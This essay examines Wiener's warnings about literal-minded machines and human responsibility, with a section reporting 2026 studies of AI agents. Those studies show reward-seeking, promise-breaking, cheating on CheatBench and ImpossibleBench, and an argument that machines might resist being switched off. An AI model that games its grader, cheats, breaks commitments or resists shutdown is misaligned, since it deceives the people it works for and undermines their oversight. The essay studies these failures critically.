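The argument from slavery probably doesn't carry over to machines. Slaves resist because they suffer, want to be free, and have families and lives of their own. None of these reasons depends on intelligence. A machine has no such reasons to resist unless someone gives it something like them, so the defiance of intelligent slaves doesn't show that intelligent machines will defy their owners. Samuel's checkers program, which Wiener himself discusses, is a counterexample. It became good enough to beat Samuel but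 kept trying to win at checkers, as he had built it to do, so a machine can get much better at pursuing a goal without the goal changing.

But the Greek philosopher in Wiener's example dominates his master without rebelling, presumably because the Roman cannot tell good advice from bad and ends up doing whatever the slave suggests. This requires only a difference in understanding, which can also exist between a person and a machine. If an owner cannot follow a machine's reasoning, he can ignore its advice and gain nothing from its intelligence, or he can take the advice and let the machine in effect decide. Sometimes he can judge the machine by its results, as Samuel could by counting the games he lost, but not when the first bad result would be a disaster.

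Wiener's claim has further support, because complete obedience to instructions does exclude some of the benefits of intelligence. If a master gives an order that would defeat his own purpose, a servant who understands the purpose would question the order. But the gadget worshiper has chosen his servant precisely because it never talks back. His human subordinates have the same defect, since he picked them for their meekness, and they are little use without him. It doesn't follow that an intelligent machine must work against what its owner really wants, because questioning a foolish order may be the best way to serve him.

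A machine might also resist without having anything like a slave's feelings. If it plans ahead, and being off would keep it from reaching its goal, then preventing anyone from switching it off helps it reach that goal. Later writers on AI safety have emphasized this argument, but it is not part of Wiener's case from slavery. The argument shows that a capable machine may have a reason to resist, but not that every capable machine will, since the reason depends on the goal its maker has given it.

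Wiener's 1949 warning is easier to defend because it mentions only possible defiance. If we let a machine decide something for itself, it may decide in a way we dislike, which is nearly true by definition. The genie suggests the stronger claim that the machine may wish us ill. But we can lack any reason to expect goodwill without having a reason to expect malice, and Wiener's words would also fit an indifferent machine.

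In 1960, Wiener had used the example of a Greek slave who was too intelligent to be fully obedient. He returned to the example in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) to argue that a machine may fail us without disobeying. Gadget-minded people, he wrote, hope that machines will take over their difficult thinking, as a Greek slave might have done for a Roman. He called this "palpably false", because a machine seeks our goals only if we design it to do so.

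### What the religious language adds

Wiener could have made his main points without religion. "The use of great powers for base purposes" is a secular definition, and an atheist can object to a boss who wants only silent servants. The Black Mass is still a useful example because it involves two people with the same power and the same beliefs who differ only in what they want, which makes it hard to blame the power itself. "Worship" also covers a fault that "misuse" would not, since a man can be wrong to rate machines above the people they replace even if his machines never hurt anyone.

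However, calling a use of machines "sorcery" condemns it before anyone has shown that its purpose is base, and it makes the machines sound uncanny. Samuel was objecting to this kind of language when he replied that a machine is not a genie.

Reviewers paid more attention to what Wiener wrote about religion in general than to what he wrote about sorcerers. The reviewer for The Harvard Crimson, who complained that religion came second to practical matters, found the book "both fascinating and frustrating". He also thought that readers without advanced mathematics could not understand many of its points even in principle. That is a fair criticism of the pages on copying machines, but Part V requires no mathematics. The reviewer singled out the discussions of fail-safe devices and of ethics in the age of automation as fascinating, but took no position on either.

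Neville Moray reviewed the British edition in *New Blackfriars*, a journal of the English Dominicans, and expected many readers to find Wiener's God remote from the God of the theologians. He called the book a fitting "last will and testament" for Wiener and recommended it highly, even at 18 shillings for 95 pages. He came closer than the Crimson's reviewer to the argument of Part V, praising Wiener's passionate concern about the misuse of cybernetics and about people who hand their responsibility over to machines. Neither reviewer discussed whether sorcery was a good name for what Wiener condemned.

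Journals of religion also covered the book. A. M. Frazier reviewed the English and German editions in *The Journal of Religion* in 1965. *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, covered it in *Reviews* (1967), along with Konrad Lorenz's *On Aggression*, and again in *Reviews* (1969), along with René Dubos's *So Human an Animal*.

### The Vatican on idols and responsibility

Sixty years later, the Vatican took up the same themes in *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a doctrinal note on artificial intelligence. The note starts from the belief that human abilities are gifts from God, which people must use for the purpose God intended. This is close to Wiener's account of the Host. The Church can therefore judge a use of AI by whether it respects human dignity and promotes the common good, a standard that Wiener lacked.

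The Vatican looks beyond motive and use to the means employed and the picture of human beings that a system contains because, according to its note, technology reflects the worldview of its developers, owners, users and regulators. On this view a design can be at fault before anyone misuses it, whereas Wiener's defence of curiosity gives makers more freedom.

The note calls it idolatry to put a human artefact in God's place, and cites the chapter of Exodus about the golden calf, probably the source of Wiener's "brazen calf". It suggests that AI may be more seductive than the old idols, which had mouths but could not speak. The idolaters it describes turn to AI for meaning and fulfilment, whereas Wiener's gadget worshiper wants a servant. The two accounts are still similar, since the note concludes that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity, which becomes a slave to its own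 work, and Wiener described gadget worshipers as "devoted priests of power".

The Vatican and Wiener disagree about comparing people with machines. The Vatican's note warns that treating human intelligence and AI as too nearly equivalent may lead us to value people for the work they can do. Wiener compared the two by what they do. The danger is real, but it doesn't follow from his method, because we can compare what a person and a machine do without measuring the person's worth by it. Wiener thought that any sensible man would put human purposes first.

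They agree much more about responsibility. The note states that only the human being, not the machine, is truly a moral agent. It grants that responsibility is hard to assign when a learning system produces a bad result, and asks for accountability at every stage. It holds that responsibility starts with those who develop, produce, manage and oversee the system, and that users share it because they have delegated their power. The note also combines the two sides of the 1960 dispute, holding that AI systems pursue goals people have assigned to them, as Samuel argued, and that people may lose control as the systems learn for themselves, as Wiener argued. Near the end it quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev: "it is unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine".

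Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, which he signed on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). In his address presenting it ten days later, Leo XIV (2026) said that AI must be "disarmed" and freed from "logics" that make it an instrument of domination, exclusion and death. He said that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone, and that people should never separate decisions about technology from conscience and responsibility.

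Wiener would have agreed about conscience, but his sorcerer is always a person with a base motive. The Pope's word "logics" also covers a company or an army that puts machines to a terrible use although nobody in it set out to do wrong, a case Wiener's account of sorcery leaves out.

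## Why do the wishes in Wiener's stories go wrong?

The wishes in Wiener's stories go wrong mainly because magic grants exactly what a person asks for, and the person asks for the wrong thing. Wiener calls magic literal-minded and expects learning machines to be the same. He tells the stories in Part V to show that sorcery is dangerous in this life as well as sinful. Yet the people in them are hardly sorcerers in his sense, because none of them has a base purpose. A fisherman opens a jar, a boy dodges his chores, and a family wishes for £200. The stories therefore also apply to people who use machines for decent ends.

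### Three tales of magic

In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, the sorcerer leaves his apprentice alone with orders to fill the water butt. The apprentice remembers scraps of a spell and makes the broom fetch the water. Wiener has some sympathy for him, and calls laziness the true mother of invention. He recalls a boy whose job was to pull the valve string on one of Newcomen's early steam engines. The boy tied the string to a moving part, which led engineers to the automatic valve gear. The apprentice's broom also works promptly and efficiently. But when the butt overflows, he finds he has forgotten the words to stop the broom, and he has nearly drowned by the time his master comes home.

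The apprentice made two mistakes, and either would have been harmless without the other. He told the broom to carry water when he wanted a full barrel, and he started it without knowing how to stop it. A cistern with a float valve avoids the first mistake because the rising water shuts off the supply. Unlike the broom, the cistern uses feedback, as a thermostat does.

The boy was also short of time. In his 1960 article, Wiener imagined him drowning before he could find the right charm in his master's library, so having the charm in the house did not save him.

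In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a sergeant-major back from India shows an English working family a dried paw that can grant three wishes to each of three owners. The first owner's last wish was for death. The father wishes for £200. A man from the factory where the son works comes to tell them that their son has been killed in an accident there. He says the company doesn't accept responsibility but offers the family £200. At the mother's suggestion they wish their son back, and something knocks at the door in the dark. They use the third wish to send it away.

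In Jacobs's tale, the wish goes wrong because the father leaves a condition unstated. He never says that the money must not come from his son's death, because nobody would think to say it. Another person would have taken that condition for granted, along with similar ones too numerous to list.

The paw seems deliberately cruel, though, and not just literal-minded. An indifferent power could have produced £200 in many ways that hurt nobody, and the holy man who enchanted the paw wanted to prove the folly of defying fate. This makes the story a weaker analogy for machines, which aren't meant to teach a lesson. But a machine can reach an equally bad result without cruelty if it searches for the most efficient way to a goal. Protecting things usually takes resources, so the most efficient way often sacrifices whatever the instructions left out.

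Literal-mindedness doesn't explain the tale of the fisherman and the jinni, from the *Thousand Nights and a Night*, very well. A fisherman pulls up a jar sealed by King Solomon, breaks the seal and releases an enormous jinni. Early in his long imprisonment the jinni had meant to reward whoever freed him, but he has since resolved to kill that person. The fisherman flatters him into showing how so great a being could fit into so small a jar, then shuts the lid on him.

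In 1960 Wiener listed the tale of the fisherman and the jinni among those that assume magic is literal-minded, and in the book he again gave all three tales the same moral. But the fisherman has asked for nothing. The jinni arguably keeps to the letter of a vow, but the vow is his own, so the fisherman had no chance to word it better. The danger in this tale is that the released power is hostile to the person who released it. The fisherman escapes by playing on the jinni's vanity, which would not have helped the apprentice because a broom has none.

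Samuel had objected to the genie because a machine has no will of its own. That is a fair objection to the fisherman's tale, so Wiener's argument about machines is stronger without the genie. The objection does not apply to the other two tales, in which the harm comes from an order someone gave.

### What the criterion leaves out

Wiener argued that a learning machine set to play for victory will deliver victory if it delivers anything, and will ignore every consideration that the rules of victory omit. This does no harm in checkers, but he worried about a war game whose rules omit the survival of your own side.

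Armies have long practised with war games, which have always been out of date. Wiener repeats the saying that good generals fight the last war and bad ones the war before the last. He suspected that the United States and the Soviet Union were considering learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. He had little evidence for this, and wrote only that he knew of nothing to contradict it. But his account of what would go wrong does not depend on whether anyone had such plans in 1964.

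A machine that learns needs a record of past games, and there is no record of wars in which both sides used nuclear weapons. In 1960 Wiener pointed out that fighting enough such wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity, and that the weapons would change faster than anyone could gather the experience. The machine would therefore have to learn from a game whose rules people had made up. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might well find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" and destroyed the country.

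Wiener explains why people might fail to count national survival. Nobody is an expert on nuclear war, so the damage can only be guessed at, and those who guess lowest can pose as patriots. He adds that if such a war makes no sense, the generals and admirals lose much of their purpose, the missile companies lose an ideal market in which the customer can use each product only once, and even the clergy lose the enthusiasm that goes with a crusade. Wiener names nobody, and the passage is satire more than evidence. But it suggests that people who write a criterion may have reasons of their own to leave something out, whereas the father in "The Monkey's Paw" simply did not think of his son.

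### Too many bottles

Wiener gave a more ordinary example in 1960. An owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. By the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the factory has made so many bottles he cannot sell that he goes bankrupt. Wiener gave no figures, so the ones below are invented.

Suppose customers buy up to 1,000 bottles a day at 10 cents each, and each bottle costs 6 cents to make. The machine's score is the number of bottles it makes.

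| Bottles made per day (the score) | Bottles sold | Income | Cost | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | $50 | $30 | $20 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | $100 | $90 | $10 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | $100 | $120 | −$20 |

Raising output from 1,000 to 2,000 bottles a day doubles the machine's score but turns a daily profit of $40 into a loss of $20. After 180 days the owner has 180,000 unsold bottles and has lost $3,600, when he could have made $7,200. The machine has worked properly throughout and has done very well by the only measure it has.

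Up to 1,000 bottles a day, each extra bottle earns 4 cents, so the score and the profit rise together. Beyond that, each extra bottle loses 6 cents. An owner whose machine could make no more than 900 a day might have relied on the bottle count for years as a good guide to profit. He would discover the flaw only after buying a faster machine.

Wiener wrote that a partial view of human purposes had been fairly harmless because people lacked the technical means to carry it very far. Their weakness had protected them from "the full destructive impact of human folly". Producing more food is a safe aim when hunger is the great threat, but not when there is already too much food.

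Wiener found the same pattern in medicine. At a dinner he attended, a group of doctors, one of them a Nobel laureate, talked about attacking old age as a disease and postponing death indefinitely. He found the idea terrifying. Doctors could safely try to prolong every life while they could do little about most deaths, but he did not believe humanity could survive long if they succeeded with everyone. His conclusion depends on how many children people would have, which he does not discuss.

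The owner of the bottle factory can make the machine stop at 1,000 bottles by scoring it on profit. But if the machine can also choose the glass, it might switch to a thinner kind that costs 5 cents a bottle and sometimes breaks in a customer's hand. Daily profit would then rise to $50 until people stopped buying. The owner can add a rule about breakages. He can fix each fault once he has thought of it or suffered from it, so a lot depends on how much damage the machine does first.

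### When people can still turn back

People normally use feedback to get what they want. They compare their progress with what they expected and change course if something looks wrong. Wiener stressed that this feedback "goes through us", so we can turn back before it is too late. He thought catastrophe much more likely when the feedback is inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has reached its final goal. An owner who counted his stock every week would find 7,000 spare bottles after the first week and would have lost only $140.

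Wiener's example was a car that steers itself by photoelectric cells. He said he would hate to ride on its first trial unless it had a handle that would let him take over if he found himself "driving smack into a tree". The handle works if the passenger sees the tree, realises that the car will not avoid it, and has time to act. At 60 miles an hour, a passenger who needs a second and a half to notice and react will have travelled 132 feet before he touches the handle.

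In the 1960 article, Wiener treated this as a general problem of time scales. A machine that works much faster than its operator does not "gear together" with him properly, and Wiener added that the same trouble arises whichever of the two is slower. A scientist is fast compared with the development of science, in which fifty years are like a day in one person's life. He sees only a small part of the process he is helping to advance, and has to use his imagination to judge where it leads. In the bottle factory, too, the owner is in trouble because news of the unsold bottles reaches him so slowly, even if the machine is not especially fast.

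Speed, irreversible effects and late information all make a flawed criterion more dangerous, and they can occur separately. The apprentice can see what the broom is doing but cannot stop it. The bottle maker could have stopped his machine at any moment if he had known he should. The parents in Jacobs's story still have two wishes left when they hear of the accident, but neither gives them back the son they had. A launch of nuclear missiles combines all three dangers, which is presumably why Wiener returned to it so often.

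Engineers in Wiener's day put much faith in failsafe devices, which make a machine break down in a way that does little harm. For example, a failing pump should empty itself of water rather than explode under pressure. Wiener accepted such devices as legitimate and perhaps necessary against a particular danger that people understand. But he denied that they were sufficient, because dangers that nobody has recognised "do not bear a label on their face".

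A further reason, which Wiener does not spell out, is that a failsafe device acts when a machine fails, and a literal-minded machine has not failed by its own criterion. A switch that shut down the bottle factory when a furnace overheated would not have shut it down when the warehouse filled up. A switch that measured the stock could have done so, but only someone who already knew that overproduction was possible would think of installing one.

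### Do machines that understand people still go wrong?

Goethe's broom understands nothing, but today's language models can usually infer that a man who asks for £200 would like his son to live, so many people conclude that literal-mindedness is a problem of the past. Lack of understanding does explain some failures of older systems. Researchers rewarded one game-playing program for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. Without any understanding of what they wanted, it learned to run to the right and ignore the coin.

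A machine can fail to do what people mean for two reasons. It may misunderstand the request, or its makers may have trained it towards a flawed measure, which it follows even when it could correctly state what the person wanted. Better understanding fixes only the first problem. Recent studies have found both problems.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the first. In one of its examples, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks an AI agent, a model that can use software tools to carry out tasks, to add a module that tries the payment again. The records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through and only the reply was lost. An agent that does just what the user said will charge customers twice. The request leaves out a condition, as the wish in "The Monkey's Paw" does, but here the agent could have discovered the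 condition by reading the records.

Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks of this kind. Each task had five requirements. The user's first instruction included at most two of them, and the agent could work out the rest from the project's files or by running its code. When the instructions included all five, the eight strongest models met every requirement on the first attempt in 61% to 83% of tasks. With the incomplete instructions, their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6-Sol's rate fell from 64% to 11%.

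A simulated user then complained about a visible consequence, such as a double charge, and the agents could try again, up to four times in all. None of the eight matched the result it had achieved with full instructions. After a complaint, their most common failure was to fix only the case the user had mentioned without finding the rule behind it.

The tasks are deliberately harsh, since the first instruction often covered none of the five requirements, but users commonly leave things out. Liu and colleagues looked at 100 real sessions between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the first instructions omitted something that later proved necessary. Current models can look beyond the words of a request, though they often stop too soon. On the tasks, the agents met more of the requirements when told to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed than when told to treat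 it as complete.

The second fault is harder to detect, because a model that aims for a good grade will usually do the same thing as one that aims to help. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, examines whether such training teaches a model to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. The researchers call this reward-seeking.

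They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at several points in a capability training run that included no safety training. To separate the grader's wishes from everyone else's, they trained two copies of each version on invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could not finish without a certain editing tool, and made it promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

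The longer paper on the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the results, each from about 300 trials.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. Misunderstanding does not explain this well. In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that its grade would depend on passing the tests, made the promise and broke it. In another trial, a user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 after a stray block of data suggested that a grader would reward even numbers.

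Højmark and colleagues picked these transcripts as striking examples, so they do not show how common such reasoning is. The percentages come from intermediate versions without safety training, so they do not describe a product on sale. But the team got similar results with a second test of honesty and checked the method on models whose training it knew. After Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained an open model to cheat on tests for reward, the grader's measured influence on one point of coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. With a second model, it rose only from 2 to 15.

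*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing language models, reports evidence for the same conclusion from two related DeepSeek models. The one trained with heavy reinforcement learning exploited loopholes in 13.9% of cases on one benchmark, compared with 0.6% for the other. This is only one pair of models, and the survey treats the result as suggestive.

Released models also break rules that they can state. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test from the Center for AI Safety, gave nine agents assignments in ten categories. Each assignment made clear that the agent should do its own work. In most, the researchers also planted a clue leading to something like an answer key or a rival's entry. Using the clue counted as cheating, but finding it did not. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall cheating rate, 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 the highest, 77.9%.

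In one trial, an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After seven of its designs were rejected, it found a colleague's submission. It wrote that using the file would misrepresent its abilities and that it should not look, then opened the file in its next action. A clearer explanation of the task would not have helped. Telling agents not to cheat often reduced cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it.

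These rates measure how agents respond to planted temptations, so everyday rates may be quite different. Some of what looks like cheating is misunderstanding. In a chess task, an earlier prompt asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms, which might seem to invite outside help. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues instead asked agents to demonstrate their ability against other players.

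Something like Wiener's handle can help here too. In the ImpossibleBench benchmark, the tests contradict the written task, so an agent can pass only by cheating. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that cheating fell from 54% to 9% when the agent could stop and flag the problem for a person. Unlike the handle in Wiener's car, which the passenger takes hold of, this option relies on the agent to hand back control, and some agents still did not.

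The term "literal-minded" fits agents that break promises less well than it fits agents that charge customers twice. A model that seeks reward may disregard the user's words altogether, but it is still following a criterion that people set, as Wiener expected. In that case, the wish that matters is the one its makers built into the training, and the user may not know what it was.

### Russell and the purpose put into the machine

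Near the end of the 1960 article, Wiener warned about machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that we lack the data to intervene before they finish. If we use such a machine, he wrote, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this sentence well known among AI researchers. His *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* quotes it to introduce what he calls value alignment, the problem of giving machines objectives that match our own. In a set of slides, he places it beside the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. He adds that researchers in AI, economics, statistics and control theory (Wiener's own field) all assume that somebody else will supply the right objective.

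Russell shortens Wiener's sentence, leaving out the phrase about a colourful imitation and, more importantly, the reason we cannot interfere. Wiener's reason in this passage was that the machine acts too fast and we know too little. Russell adds a different one, that a very intelligent machine would keep people from switching it off. Because the shortened sentence fits either reason, readers who know only Russell's version may mistake his argument for Wiener's.

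Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the usual approach to AI the "standard model", in which people define a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He thinks that outside games and laboratories there is very little chance of stating our objectives completely and correctly. A highly competent machine with an incomplete instruction is enough for this to end badly, even if the machine is neither conscious nor malicious. He jokes that this is why people always use a genie's third wish to undo the first two, though in Jacobs's story the third wish undoes only the second.

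Russell goes further than Wiener and proposes building machines whose only purpose is to realise human values, but which start out uncertain what those values are and learn about them from people's choices. He says this uncertainty "in a way" sidesteps Wiener's problem, because nobody has to put the complete purpose into the machine beforehand.

Russell and his colleagues (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) expressed this mathematically in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person values, but at first only the person knows what that is. The best strategies include teaching by the person and active learning by the robot. For example, a robot learning to make coffee might ask what a button does, and its owner might show it where he keeps the spare beans.

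The bottle factory can show why such a machine would let its owner stop it. Suppose the machine could increase output to 2,000 bottles a day, and estimates a 70% chance that the owner has a use for the extra 1,000. If he does, they are worth another $40 a day to him. If not, they cost him $60 a day. Going ahead without asking is worth 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = $10 a day on average. If the owner can block the change whenever he doesn't want it, the average rises to 0.7 × 40 = $28. The veto is therefore worth $18 a day, and the machine serves its own purpose better by leaving it in place. A machine certain that he wanted the bottles would value the veto at zero and have no reason to protect it.

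Wiener complained in the book that designing a machine to seek our goals requires us to foresee every step, whereas people normally look ahead only so far and think again when new difficulties arise. Russell's machine would address this by letting its makers continue to rethink after they had started it.

But the remedy may not work in practice. The proofs cover simple cases and rest on assumptions that Russell describes as reasonable but not strictly true. In the factory example, the $28 figure assumes that the owner always judges correctly. Someone also has to train the machine to care about human values, and Højmark and colleagues found that training can produce a model that cares about its grader instead. Finally, a veto helps only if the owner hears about the bottles in time.

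## Why can a maker not hand responsibility to the machine?

An owner who can stop a machine also has to explain why he didn't. Wiener suspected that some people wanted machines so that they could avoid such explanations. In Part V of *God and Golem, Inc.*, he thinks that the desire to avoid personal responsibility for a dangerous or disastrous decision "must play a very considerable role" in the gadget worshiper's motives. Such a person can place the responsibility on chance, on superiors whose policies he cannot question, or on a machine that he cannot fully understand but that has a "presumed objectivity".

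Wiener thought a maker could not hand responsibility to a machine, because somebody chose what the machine was to do and set it going, and that person remains responsible for the choice whatever the machine does later. But he never set out the argument in full, and the book contains no complete theory of what designers owe to other people. The people he describes evading responsibility are mostly commanders and organisers, who deploy machines but do not make them, so the reader has to piece together the case against the maker from several passages.

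### Lots, orders, blanks and the button

Wiener's first example is castaways who draw lots to decide which of them the others will eat first. If four men draw, each has a one-in-four chance of dying, and nobody has picked the victim out of dislike or because he was weak. This makes the draw fairer, and wanting to be fair is different from wanting to avoid responsibility. But the lots decide only who dies. The men had already agreed that somebody would, and one of them still has to kill him.

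The second example is Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Israel tried him in Jerusalem in 1961 and hanged him the following year. The *Judgment in the Trial of Adolf Eichmann* quotes his testimony that "responsibility and the matter of conscience" lay with the heads of the state. He also said that after the Wannsee Conference of January 1942, where senior officials coordinated the killing, he had felt like "a Pontius Pilate washing his hands", because the men at the top had decided and he "had only to obey".

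In a letter two days before his execution, Eichmann asked Israel's president to draw a line between the leaders and people like himself, "forced to serve as mere instruments in the hands of the leaders". Israel released the letter decades later, according to DW's *Israel releases Nazi Eichmann's plea for clemency* (2016), so Wiener cannot have read it. But it makes his comparison closer, because Eichmann described himself as a kind of tool.

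Wiener then mentions the custom of giving a firing squad some blank cartridges among the live ones, so that each man can hope he did not fire a fatal shot. He was sure that the official who pushes the button in the "next (and last) atomic war" would soothe his conscience in the same way, whichever side he was on. This prediction isn't evidence, but it is the case Wiener cared about most. An official with orders from above and a machine's calculation in front of him could use all the excuses Wiener describes at once.

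A machine is consistent only in applying a criterion that somebody chose. People presume it is objective because it has no grudge, no career to protect and no favourites, but even if it lacks all of these, it may still be wrong. A small change of weights was enough to make Wiener's checkers machine play a different move, and both moves would have looked equally impartial to someone who did not know about the weights.

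Wiener ends with an old trick in magic, the vow to sacrifice the first living creature one sees after coming home safely. He names nobody, but in the Book of Judges Jephthah makes a vow of this kind before a battle, and his daughter comes out to meet him. Of Wiener's examples, this is the most like programming a machine. Jephthah fixed a rule before he knew what he would have to sacrifice, and then treated the result as something that had happened to him.

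### The whirlwind

Wiener had made the same argument ten years earlier in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. A man with a sense of tragedy, he wrote, will not "calmly transfer to the machine made in his own image" the responsibility for choosing good or evil, "without continuing to accept a full responsibility for that choice". On this view, a person may let a machine decide something but remains responsible for the decision.

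On the next page, in the sentence for which people remember the passage, Wiener writes that if a man does not understand what such machines are like, "to throw the problem of his responsibility on the machine" is to cast it to the winds and find it "coming back seated on the whirlwind". He was adapting the prophet Hosea, who said that those who sow the wind will reap the whirlwind. The safe date for the quotation is 1954, because the wording comes from that year's revised edition, which differs a good deal from the 1950 book.

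Wiener adds that it makes no difference whether the machine can learn. He compares a decision-making machine that cannot learn to the monkey's paw, because it is completely literal-minded. Its user has no excuse, since he could have examined the laws of its action before relying on it. A machine that learns is like the genie in the bottle, and nothing obliges it to decide as we would have decided or in a way that we can accept. Its user has no excuse either, since he should have known this when he opened the bottle. (By 1964 Wiener expected learning machines to be literal-minded too, so he no longer kept the two dangers apart.)

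### Three claims and an argument

Wiener makes three independent claims without distinguishing them. The first is that people turn to machines partly to avoid responsibility. The second is that they are still responsible for what happens. The third is that anyone who starts such a machine has a duty to think hard beforehand about what he is asking it to do.

Wiener's claim about motives has the least support, as he half admitted, and Eichmann is a poor example. The judges did not believe that his conscience had troubled him. They found that he had worked from conviction and with great initiative, and they cited handwritten notes, made years after the war, in which he repeated the slogan that the enemy must be exterminated. A man who approves of what he is doing has little reason to hide his part in it from himself, and he needs the excuse only later, when he is on trial. The trial therefore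 shows that Eichmann pleaded that the responsibility lay elsewhere, but not that he had joined the system so that he could make that plea.

The other two claims do not depend on motives. An engineer who automates a decision because the machine is faster has as much to answer for as one who wants to hide behind it. The argument about blame, which Wiener never numbered or stated in one place, goes roughly like this:

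1. People choose the criterion that the machine pursues.
2. People choose to build the machine and to put it to work, and they could have refrained.
3. They know when they do so that they cannot foresee everything it will do.
4. Someone who freely exposes others to a serious risk is responsible for the harm that results, unless he had good reason to take the risk and took reasonable care to reduce it.
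5. The machine cannot answer for itself.
6. So the people who made those choices keep whatever responsibility they have for the harm, and cannot pass it to the machine.

Wiener gives the first and third premises in Part II, where he insists on a clear criterion and denies that a designer must have foreseen a learning machine's habits. His refusal to help a missile builder in 1947 shows that he took the second seriously. The fourth is a reconstruction, and it includes an exception because otherwise every surgeon who loses a patient would be to blame.

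Wiener assumes the fifth premise without arguing for it. Answering for a harm takes more than explaining what one did, which current chatbots can do. One must also be able to recognise the harm as a wrong, make amends, or at least lose something by it. Transformer's *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* takes the stricter line that AI systems must remain "legal objects, never subjects" however complex they become. Wiener's argument requires the premise to hold only for the machines that people are actually using.

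The fifth premise, that the machine cannot answer for itself, does not by itself show that a person is responsible. Lightning cannot answer for itself either, and nobody concludes that some person must be responsible for the barn it burns. The fifth premise rules out the machine, while the first four give a reason to look among its makers and deployers. The argument does not divide the responsibility between them. If a company chooses a machine's criterion and a hospital or an army decides to use the machine, each has made a different choice and has to answer for that choice.

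### Can a maker plead that he could not have known?

Ignorance often excuses people, but not Wiener's maker, who knows there is something he doesn't know and goes ahead anyway. A host who serves poisoned fish, by contrast, is not to blame if he had no way of telling that it was bad. Aristotle discusses a case similar to the maker's in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Some lawmakers doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk because, although the drunkard did not know what he was doing, he could have avoided getting drunk. Similarly, a maker may be unable to foresee what his machine will do on a given day, but he could have kept it off the market until he knew more.

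How much he doesn't know is sometimes measurable. Suppose a machine has run 300 times without doing any harm. If it did harm on one run in 100, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the maker can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower than that. But if 10,000 people then use the machine once a day, a rate just below one in 100 would still mean almost 100 accidents every day. After 300,000 clean runs he could be equally confident of a rate below one in 100,000, which would mean at most about one accident every ten days. In neither case can he say whom the machine will hurt or how. He can say how much danger his tests have failed to rule out, and he chose how many tests to run. (All this assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is another thing he has to find out.)

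The third premise is true of almost everything people do. Nobody who builds a bridge or brings up a child can foresee all the consequences, so knowing that one cannot foresee everything is not enough to justify blame. Blame also depends on the fourth premise, which concerns how serious the risk was, what reason there was for taking it and what care the maker took. A maker who tested thoroughly, started on a small scale and kept the means to stop the machine might still cause a death that nobody could have expected. On this reconstruction he would not be to blame for it, but it would not follow that the machine was to blame.

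Wiener sometimes wrote as if such a maker would deserve no mercy. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* he describes a tragic world where even the man "whose sole crime is ignorance of the gods and the world around him" receives a fitting punishment. This is often how things happen, since bad navigators and unlucky ones both drown at sea, but it is too harsh as a rule for blame because it ignores whether the man could have learned better.

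Wiener's demand on designers in *God and Golem, Inc.* has a similar fault. He says that in designing a goal-seeking machine we must foresee all the steps of the process. Yet he had already argued, from Samuel's checkers program, that a learning machine can develop habits its designer did not foresee. If both statements are literally true, nobody may build a learning machine, and Wiener clearly did not believe that. It would be more reasonable to require designers to find out what they can, and to limit what the machine can do in proportion to what they still don't know.

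### Does a creator answer for a creature that chooses freely?

A maker might claim that the machine made its own decision. Theologians have long argued over a harder version of this defence. If God made human beings, gave them all their powers and knew what they would do with them, it is hard to see why he is not responsible for their sins. Wiener comes close to this problem in Part II when he says that the Devil seems to get all his ability to act from God. But he asks only whether God and the Devil can play a real game, not who is to blame for the Devil's moves.

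The usual answer is that God gave his creatures free will and permits their sins without committing them. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, compared sin to a limp. A lame man's power of movement makes him walk, but his crooked leg makes him limp. Likewise, God causes the action in a sin, but the defect comes from the creature.

Aquinas's defence does not help an engineer much, because the engineer also made the part that causes the fault. If a driving system brakes late, both the braking and the lateness come from the data, criterion and training procedure that its developers chose. Aquinas could trace the fault in a sin to the sinner's free will, but the machine has nothing equivalent.

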